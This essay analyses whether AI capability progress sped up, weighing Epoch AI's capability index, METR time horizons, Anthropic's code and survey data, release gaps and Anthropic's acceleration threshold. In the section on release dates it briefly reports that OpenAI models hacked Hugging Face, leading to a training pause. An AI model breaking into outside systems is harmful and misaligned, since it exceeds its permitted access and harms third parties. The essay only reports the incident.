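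The date of a company's first reasoning model may also be a poor guide to when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) suggested after METR's review that Anthropic began this training later than OpenAI. To test that, an analyst needs a date from Anthropic's training records. Inferring the date from the bend in Anthropic's scores would be circular, because the bend is what the analyst is trying to explain.

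## Breaks in industry-wide capability trends

A single company releases too few models to show exactly when its progress changed speed. The whole industry releases many more, and Epoch AI dated the 2024 speed-up using the best score any company's model had reached by each date.

### From 149 models to one date

Different models have taken different benchmarks, so the ECI has to put results from many tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, models a score on a benchmark as

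score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The S-shaped curve σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It scales the results so that the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

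To look for a bend in the capability trend, Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The standard index excludes models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark scores, but Epoch AI included some of them to extend the series. It then kept only the 17 models that scored higher than every earlier model.

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to those 17 scores, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors. It then repeated the search on random samples of the data to see how much the date depended on particular models.

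| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI has much better evidence that progress sped up than about when it did. The intervals for the two slopes don't overlap, but the interval for the date covers 17 months. Epoch AI later changed how it fitted the two halves of the line, and its best estimate of the date moved by only one day.

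### How much better the bent line fits

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two on AIC and BIC, standard measures that combine the size of the errors with a penalty for each estimated parameter. Lower scores are better. The bent line has four parameters, including the date of the bend, so its scores include some penalty for searching for that date.

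| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Bent line | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which puts the probability of a bend at about 85% for someone who initially thought a bend and a straight line equally likely. In 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the bent line had the better AIC in 90% and the better BIC in about 80%.

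The published figures also allow a rough Chow test. The AIC values imply that adding the bend cuts the squared errors by about 42%, which gives a test statistic of about 10. That is above the 1% threshold for a date fixed in advance but below Hansen's threshold of 12.16 for a date found by searching the data. Neither threshold suits a trend line, so the check is only rough, but it also suggests that a bend is likely, though not certain.

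The slope before the bend is the weakest part of the analysis. In Epoch AI's table of scores, only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before 8 April 2024, four of them before 2023. The score of the earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, has an interval from 82 to 110.

Those six models also did not improve at a steady rate. The best score rose by 14.6 points in the three months to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, by 7.2 in the year to GPT-4, and by 0.8 in the year to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Progress was therefore unusually slow in the months before the bend, and part of the speed-up could be other companies catching up after GPT-4 had moved far ahead. But catching up should have taken only months, and the faster pace has lasted about two years.

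Epoch AI says that its conclusions barely change if it leaves out models from before 2023. That would leave only two models from before April 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Their scores are nearly equal, which would make the speed-up look even larger, but two models are very little data for estimating the earlier trend.

### The bend in METR's time horizons

Epoch AI ran the same kind of search on METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. An acceleration of that size would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

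*METR Time Horizons*, the forecast that expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, gives a larger figure. METR's original report noted that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks to its test and removed some flawed ones. On the new version, horizons doubled about every four months across 2024 and 2025, and about every three months in 2025 alone. The forecast uses a doubling time between those two, 3.5 months, which is half the earlier seven.

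Fitting a separate trend to models from 2024 onwards means assuming a date for the change, whereas Epoch AI estimated one. The estimated date isn't very stable. An independent analyst refitted METR's trend thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, at least five months before Epoch AI's date for the same measure.

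### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's first analysis did not test whether progress had been accelerating smoothly all along. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
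| Bent line | A straight line with at most one bend | Changes once or not at all |
| Logarithmic | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

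A flexible curve can match past data by chance, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It fitted the curves to early models and measured their errors on models from the next six months, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first round used models up to June 2024.

Epoch AI compared how well different trend lines predicted four measures of AI capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held across four ways of preparing the data,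 including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress was growing. If one of those curves is right, the trend had no break in April 2024.

WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

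The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, such as judging the quality of an argument.

In a later estimate based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. It classified every model up to and including GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except for seven named reasoning models, and every later model as reasoning.

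Under this rule, the two groups overlap only from September 2024 to February 2025. Outside that period, a model's group depends only on its date, so almost any industry-wide change in late 2024 could produce two lines with different slopes. The overlap is therefore the most useful part of the data. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released six days earlier and the best non-reasoning model at the time, scored 135.2. Their 90% intervals don't overlap. A change that helped every company's models equally couldn't explain such a large gap.

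### Coding agents came too late

Epoch AI's range of dates for when growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up ends on 19 August 2024, about three months before Claude Code was widely used inside Anthropic and six months before its public preview. Epoch AI dates the speedup in METR's time horizons to October 2024, which is also slightly too early for Claude Code to explain it, even without allowing time for the tool's use to lead to better models.

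The argument holds regardless of the bend's exact date. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models was at about 134 in mid-December 2024, and o1 scored more than eight points above it. The jump had therefore already happened, at a different company, two months before Anthropic released the public preview of Claude Code.

Older tools such as autocomplete and chatbots are harder to rule out on dates alone, because programmers had them by 2023. But Demirer and colleagues estimated that autocomplete raised software releases by only about 10%. Even if AI developers gained several times as much, that would be well below the 85% speed-up in Epoch AI's best estimate.

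### The first reasoning models were late too

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate for the break and more than three weeks after the end of the 90% interval. Ruling out coding agents as an explanation because they arrived after the interval would mean ruling out reasoning models too.

Models without long reasoning were also improving faster by then. In Epoch AI's later data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. By GPT-4.5, less than eleven months later, it had risen another 10 points, a pace of about 11 points a year. The single slope of 6 points a year hides this change. The early scores are uncertain by several points, and GPT-4's unusually long lead makes the first period look slow, so the true difference in pace is probably smaller.

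METR's time horizons, as compiled by Epoch AI, show a similar pattern. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The intervals overlap heavily, but o1-preview was clearly not far ahead of everything else.

One possible explanation is that companies were already using more reinforcement learning before they trained models to reason at length. Some people suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was so good at programming. Better training data could have had a similar effect. There is no public date to test either explanation against.

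The early date could also come from the method. Epoch AI's bent line can change slope but can't jump. If reasoning models caused both a jump and a steeper slope in September 2024, the best-fitting line would steepen before the jump, because that would reduce its errors afterwards.

Epoch AI's later estimates show how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so if both lines are extended backwards, they meet 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a change that began in September.

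This removes much of the conflict between the April date and the reasoning-model explanation, but it doesn't explain why non-reasoning models improved faster in 2024. Reasoning models probably account for a large part of the speed-up, and some other change in training probably contributed from earlier that year. Even if the fitted line places the jump too early, the timing still doesn't support coding agents as the cause, because o1's actual score came before the public preview.

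### Whether the tests changed instead of the models

The ECI and METR's horizons may share a distortion that explains their apparent agreement. The many new benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are especially good at. If these benchmarks shifted the ECI towards such skills, its growth could have sped up without the models improving any faster.

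Suppose models improve by 10 points a year at reasoning and 5 points a year at everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 7.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight on reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 9 points a year, or 20% faster, even though the models are improving at the same rate as before.

A simple weighted average suggests that a shift in the benchmarks could account for some of the speed-up but would have to be drastic to account for all of it. For example, it could account for all of it if the weight on reasoning rose from 20% to 80% while models improved three times as fast at reasoning as at everything else. The ECI's formula is more complicated than a weighted average, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

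The formula should also correct for new benchmarks that separate models more sharply, because it estimates α for each benchmark. The correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. If they don't, the ECI can still rank models fairly well, but a 10-point gap might not mean the same in 2023 as in 2025.

The trend in METR's test results could bend for a related reason. The test combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, which require a model to get many steps right. If a model succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99% raises the completion rate to 61%, but on a one-step task the gain is only one percentage point. METR fits one curve across all the tasks, so steady improvement could have shown up as a faster trend as models moved from the short tasks to the long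 ones.

WeirdML V2 is the only measure that showed no acceleration. It is also a single benchmark, so new tests can't shift its emphasis. This result fits the objection and Epoch AI's explanation equally well, and WeirdML V2 has so little early data that a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

When Epoch AI added the older models and recalculated the index, the rankings hardly changed. The largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 97th to 102nd. But the objection is about the distances between models, which can be wrong even when the order is right.

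A better test would score each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release, then search again for an acceleration. Another would let α differ between benchmarks that came before the model and those that came after. At least one person who has argued for the objection expects the first test to still show the 2024 acceleration, only slightly smaller. If the acceleration disappeared, there would be no reason to attribute it to reasoning models or any other cause.

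### Since the autumn of 2025

Epoch AI searched for a bend in the trend but excluded the first and last tenth of the dates. For the 17 record-setters, that rule ends the search around the end of August 2025, so the search could not have found a change that autumn.

METR's time horizons give conflicting evidence about what happened next. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the horizon for an 80% success rate rose quickly until o3, released in April 2025, and then seemed to return to its earlier slope. The 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. The two had previously moved together, so some of the recent growth in the 50% horizon could be measurement noise. The forecaster preferred to wait for more models before calling it a change in trend.

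Epoch AI's later ECI data run to the end of August 2026, and Epoch describes the progress of reasoning models since September 2024 as linear. The record-setting models alone show a hint of a second bend. A straight line fitted to the seven up to 7 October 2025 rises by 12.7 points a year, and one fitted to the six after that date rises by 17.3. The difference is about twice its standard error. That would be suggestive if the date had been chosen in advance, but October 2025 is of interest only because of what people later learned about Anthropic.

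The type of model setting the records had also changed. OpenAI set four of the last six records, three of them with "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. In 2025, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro scored less than half a point above the ordinary o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Pro led its ordinary version by 1.8 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro led by 3 points. A growing gain from the extra computing power would make the record rise faster even if the ordinary models were improving at the same rate as before.

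OpenAI's ordinary models show no such speed-up. They gained 7.3 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5 (11.5 points a year) and 11.1 points in the eleven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 (12 points a year). A speed-up at Anthropic alone could easily fail to show up in the industry-wide record, because Anthropic made only one of the last six record-setting models.

OpenAI's steady pace is weak evidence against an effect from coding agents. If work takes nine months to reach a released model, then work done in July 2025, when Codex had only just reached half of OpenAI's engineers, would have begun to show up in releases around April 2026. Any gain would then have had about three months to build up before GPT-5.6 Sol was released.

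## Code merged, research done and models released

Code and experiments respond to coding agents much sooner than benchmark scores do, so any effect at an AI developer should appear there first.

### Lines merged per engineer

Anthropic has published a chart of the lines of code each engineer merged per day, by quarter, from spring 2021 to spring 2026. The number stayed level through 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026, reaching eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter. METR's Thomas Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times at the start of 2026.

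The amount of code merged at Anthropic fits the adoption dates better than any capability trend does. It began to climb soon after Claude Code spread through the company in late 2024, and coding agents can affect merged code without delay. It had been flat for the previous four years, so the rise is unlikely to be the continuation of an older trend. Anthropic links the first upturn to Claude running code itself instead of suggesting code for people to copy, and the second to models working alone for longer.

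Some of this fit is to be expected, though, because coding agents produce lines of code. Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026. If that share held for the whole quarter, Claude's lines per engineer were at least 6.4 times the total an engineer used to merge, and all other lines were at most 1.6 times that total. A chart of Claude usage would have much the same shape, so the bend is better evidence that Anthropic adopted agents than that its research sped up.

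Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's customer interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes surely helped customers, but it isn't obvious that they helped anyone train a better model.

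The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. If a tenth of contributors merged 60 times as much as before and the rest 2.2 times, the average would still be eight times. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November update on its use of agents, reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

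### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa tried to work out how much extra research eight times as much code represents. He started from the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

R = C^α · N^(1 − α)

R is a researcher's output, C is code, and N is the rest of the job, such as planning experiments and writing. The exponent α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had agents. Kwa set α at 0.5 and assumed that AI gives no help with N. A researcher with eight times as much code then produces 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

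In this version, researchers keep dividing their time as they did before. Kwa's fuller version lets them move time to wherever it is most useful. If agents make coding s times faster per hour, and σ is how easily code can replace other work, then the uplift u and the increase in code M are

u = [α·s^(σ − 1) + (1 − α)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = s^σ · u^(1 − σ)

With M at 8 and α at 0.5, the formulas give these results. The middle row is the simple version.

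| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. When code is a poor replacement, researchers spend most of the time they save on the other work, so getting eight times the code takes a huge coding speed-up. A much smaller speed-up is enough when code is a good replacement, because researchers then code for most of the day.

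The estimate is far more sensitive to α, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose his value for α because it was roughly the middle of the answers he got when he asked around. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure for this padding is 1.83, which would leave 4.4 times as much real code at Anthropic and an uplift of 2.1. Agents may also speed up low-stakes code much more than code that needs care. Uneven use can also make the simple formula overstate the uplift. In the example with a few heavy users, applying the formula to each person separately gives an average uplift of 2.1 instead of 2.8.

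Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush accepted that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single measure. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half of the code is nearly worthless, the real increase is only about 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6. Rush also doubted that the people included in the average were the right group to study.

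Kwa argues against padding by pointing out that output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code, and that the newer models did not seem much wordier. This is a reasonable argument against padding as the whole explanation, but it doesn't address worthless code, which people may write more of as it becomes easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. One of his readers suggested a simple check: ask an AI to delete every line it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does, then compare how much is left.

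Kwa cites a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for converting uplift into faster AI progress, in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would then make progress 1.8 times as fast, if computing power grew no faster than it would have anyway.

The same arithmetic gives a much smaller speedup for late 2025. With 2.5 times the code, the uplift is 1.6 and progress is about 1.3 times as fast. The research behind the models Anthropic released that autumn was done even earlier, when the increase in code was smaller. Unless agents were also helping a lot with work other than coding, the increase in merged code can't explain anything close to a doubling in the pace of progress at that time.

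### Asking the researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much.

Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many people may not have thought hard about the wording or their own biases, and programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, four times would become about 2.7 times. But the people in METR's trial had less experience with AI, and the error may not be the same size.

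The poll also has no earlier round with the same question. It compares March 2026 with an imagined world without AI, so it can't show whether most of the gain came in 2024, in 2025 or in the last few weeks before the poll.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep frontier coding agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who would give up 40% of the staff values six people with agents as much as ten without, so each person with agents is equivalent to about 1.7 people without them.

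That is well below Anthropic's four, though the questions were different, and OpenAI's staff may have assumed that they could fall back on older tools. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes another OpenAI poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That suggests an agent is worth more than one extra person, while the answers to the trade-off question imply it is worth less than one. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but are too inconsistent to give a reliable multiple.

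### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the resulting index, which uses Epoch AI's six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest step, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated the work using Slack messages and other work records. Claude led under 1% of it in February 2026 and 26% in August, and did none of it with full autonomy.

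Steady improvement would also produce this apparent sharp break. Suppose the amount of a task that Claude can do varies across tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve shifts upwards at a constant speed. If 1% of tasks are above the threshold for "leads" in February and 26% in August, then almost none were above it the previous August and about 85% will be above it the following February. The share stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, even though Claude's abilities are improving no faster than before.

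The share of work that Claude leads, like the share of code it writes, doesn't measure how much more work gets done. Even if Claude took over 26% of the old workload and people spent no time on it, they could do at most 35% more work. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, so a lot of the work that Claude leads may be extra tasks that save people no time.

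Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for the ratings and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

In February 2026, when Claude led almost none of the research, engineers were already merging more than five times as much code as in 2024. If a large speed-up in research requires Claude to lead the work, that speed-up could not have begun in October 2025. Any help Claude gave at that point must have been under close direction.

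Choosing what to try remains harder for Claude than writing the code. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher's choice had led to a detour, and asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64%. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

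### Success on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI published its first report on how agents affect its research, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, on 6 September 2026. The company said that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much.

The report also gave success rates for real research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam pointed out that agents completed without help only 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. He estimated that from January to July they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. The July results looked similar to the average for the whole period, so on this reading success had stayed roughly flat.

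If the 15-minute average had come from a figure that doubled every four months, as METR's time horizons have recently done, the figure for July should have been about 25 minutes. Naam also compared the average with benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that converts ECI scores into time horizons. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should manage four-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is 16 times the 15-minute average. He accepted that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, but thought the gap was too large for that to explain all of it.

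Success rates can stay flat even as agents improve, because people give better agents harder work. A researcher who used to hand over only the easy 15-minute jobs may now hand over the awkward ones too. METR's benchmark avoids this problem because every model gets the same tasks.

OpenAI's November figures show that the success rate on longer tasks rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

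That effect could be large, because success depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers gave them equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the same agents would have a rate of 66%.

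Naam returned to the subject after the November update in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and put the 80% task length at 16 minutes. Google's data gave about nine minutes. He now argued that the OpenAI figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied, which is a weaker claim than no growth. Both findings can be true, because the 80% measure depends on reliability at short tasks, and agents can get much better at long tasks while still failing one short task in five.

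Neither reading can be used to date any effect of agents. OpenAI's monthly data begin in January 2026, months after most of its engineers started using Codex, so they include no period before adoption for comparison.

The use of agents has grown faster than anything they produce. iXBT reports that the time agents worked for each OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. Infobae dates the start of that rise to May 2026. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's industry-wide figure of 14 since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, though the gap may partly reflect the different periods and versions of the index. Most of the extra agent work is also too recent to have contributed to the models in OpenAI's trend.

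People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. They said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, in conversation with Codex. Post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

### Gaps between models

Epoch AI has published a table of ECI scores and release dates from 2023 to August 2026, which is enough to calculate how often each company released a new main model.

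A model counts if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same company. This rule leaves out most small and cheap versions without anyone having to judge which ones matter. Models released on the same day count as one. A gap between counted models belongs to the earlier period if the later model came out by the end of February 2025, the month Anthropic launched Claude Code.

| | Median gap, earlier | Median gap, later | Average gain per model, earlier | Average gain per model, later |
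|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 124 days | 63 days | 4.5 points | 2.6 points |
| OpenAI | 85 days | 57 days | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Google | 133 days | 93 days | 4.3 points | 4.2 points |

All three companies released main models more often in the later period. The change is clearest at Anthropic, where every later gap between releases was shorter than every earlier one except the 29 days between Claude 2 and Claude Instant. But each median is based on only five to eight gaps. The medians also exclude gaps that had not ended when Epoch AI collected the data on 1 September 2026. By then Anthropic had gone 84 days without a new record, and including that gap would raise its later median to 70 days.

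Anthropic's model releases also sped up too soon for coding agents to be the likely cause. The first gap between releases after Claude Code's launch was 87 days, down from 125, and it ended with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Much of the research behind that model must have predated heavy use of agents. A decision to release improvements more often explains the shorter gap better than faster research does.

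Anthropic's gain per model also fell, by over 40%, while the time between its models halved. Its best score therefore rose only slightly faster, at 16.1 points a year instead of 13.7. That increase depends on the last model, Claude Fable 5. Without it, the data end twelve days earlier with Claude Opus 4.8, and the rate is 12.7 points a year, slower than before.

One way to remove minor versions is to count a model only if it beats the last counted model by at least 2 points:

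| | Median gap, earlier | Median gap, later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 125 days | 65 days |
| OpenAI | 122 days | 113 days |
| Google | 143 days | 232 days |

With a minimum gain in score, OpenAI's later gaps are only slightly shorter than its earlier ones, and Google's are longer, though Google had only three later gaps. Anthropic's are still shorter, but they are sensitive to the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 3 points, its later median is 99 days. Requiring a minimum gain also makes the count less useful as separate evidence, because the time a company takes to gain a fixed number of points is another measure of how fast its scores rise.

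More frequent releases can make progress look faster even when research hasn't sped up. On average, the age of a company's newest public model is half the time between releases. Shortening that time from 124 days to 63 therefore brings the public about a month closer to the company's current research. At 15.5 points a year, this produces a one-time gain of about 1.3 points, which looks like a faster trend if it happens within a short data series.

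Releasing more models also creates more chances for a lucky score. If the errors in the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score among eight equally good models will be, on average, about 0.6 points above the highest among four.

Leaving out models that a company holds back can both lower and raise the count of records. Epoch AI's table doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was very probably stronger than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came out soon afterwards and count as records, so including it would add one record and remove two. The count also depends on which product lines it includes. Google's only record after February 2026 was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line, so a rule that counted only Gemini Pro models would show no new main model from Google for the rest of the period.

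Safety problems also affected release dates in 2026. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a two-week pause delays a release by two weeks, a typical OpenAI gap of 57 days between releases becomes 71, about a quarter longer, regardless of the speed of research.

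A pause can also make the next gap too short. Suppose a company plans to release models on days 60 and 120, and a safety review delays only the first one by 30 days. The gaps become 90 and 30 days, which looks like a slowdown followed by a speed-up.

OpenAI's releases in 2026 followed a similar pattern. More than four months passed between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, then at most eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra. The pause can explain only part of the first gap, because more than two months of that gap came before the Hugging Face incident in July.

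## Anthropic's own tests for faster progress

Anthropic can test its models before it releases them, so unlike outsiders, it doesn't have to work around release dates. It first published a test for acceleration in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The test supports its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that link the company's safety measures to what its models can do.

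### What counts as a dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the threshold in version 3.1 of the policy. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration of (e.g., doubling) the pace of AI progress" by automating AI research. Elsewhere, the card describes this acceleration as roughly two years of progress in one year.

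The cause matters because Anthropic wants early warning of a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. The company could cross a threshold based on speed alone by hiring more researchers or buying more chips. But requiring that AI be the cause makes the threshold much harder to apply, since a curve can show that progress doubled without showing whether AI was the reason.

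Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks because a model that failed them could hardly be speeding up research by much. By April 2026, its models were passing nearly all of them. One task is to speed up the code that trains a language model, and a fourfold gain counts as four to eight hours of a person's work. Opus 4.5 had already averaged a 17-fold gain, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold.

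Anthropic therefore started checking whether its overall progress had sped up. It argues that if there is no overall acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't causing one. This argument has a gap, because AI could be making up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen from 15 points a year to 10 as the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out, but AI added 5. The trend would look unchanged even though AI had made progress 50% faster than it would have been. Hiding a doubling would take a much bigger coincidence, since the underlying pace would have to halve at the same time.

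### How Anthropic builds its index

Anthropic measures overall progress with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's own test results. The combined data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The method can score a model from whichever benchmarks it was tested on, though the errors are larger when there are few benchmarks.

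Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores, because only a few models and benchmarks link its internal results to the public ones. A poor link matters less for the trend among Anthropic's own models, since stretching the whole scale would multiply the earlier and later slopes by the same factor.

A bigger problem was that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Under the index's formula, a gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 73% on a well-matched benchmark raises a score on an easy one only from 95% to 98%. A small error in a score near 100% therefore causes a large error in estimated capability. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the resulting error bars for Mythos Preview as "quite large".

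Those refits can't correct for the original choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic used the benchmarks it already tracked, and a company is likely to track the skills it most wants to improve. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, in which mathematics drives more of the progress at the top.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

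To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits a bent line to its record-setting models, as Epoch AI did, but it doesn't search for the date that fits best. It tries the bend at each of the three models before the newest one and divides the later slope by the earlier slope. For Mythos Preview, this slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic's chart gave these figures for the two most recent break dates:

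| Bend placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The higher ratio depends on one new model and a two-month period. A 2-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by about 12 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the model 30 days later, that slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9. The lower ratio is more credible because it covers more than four months and includes Opus 4.6's score.

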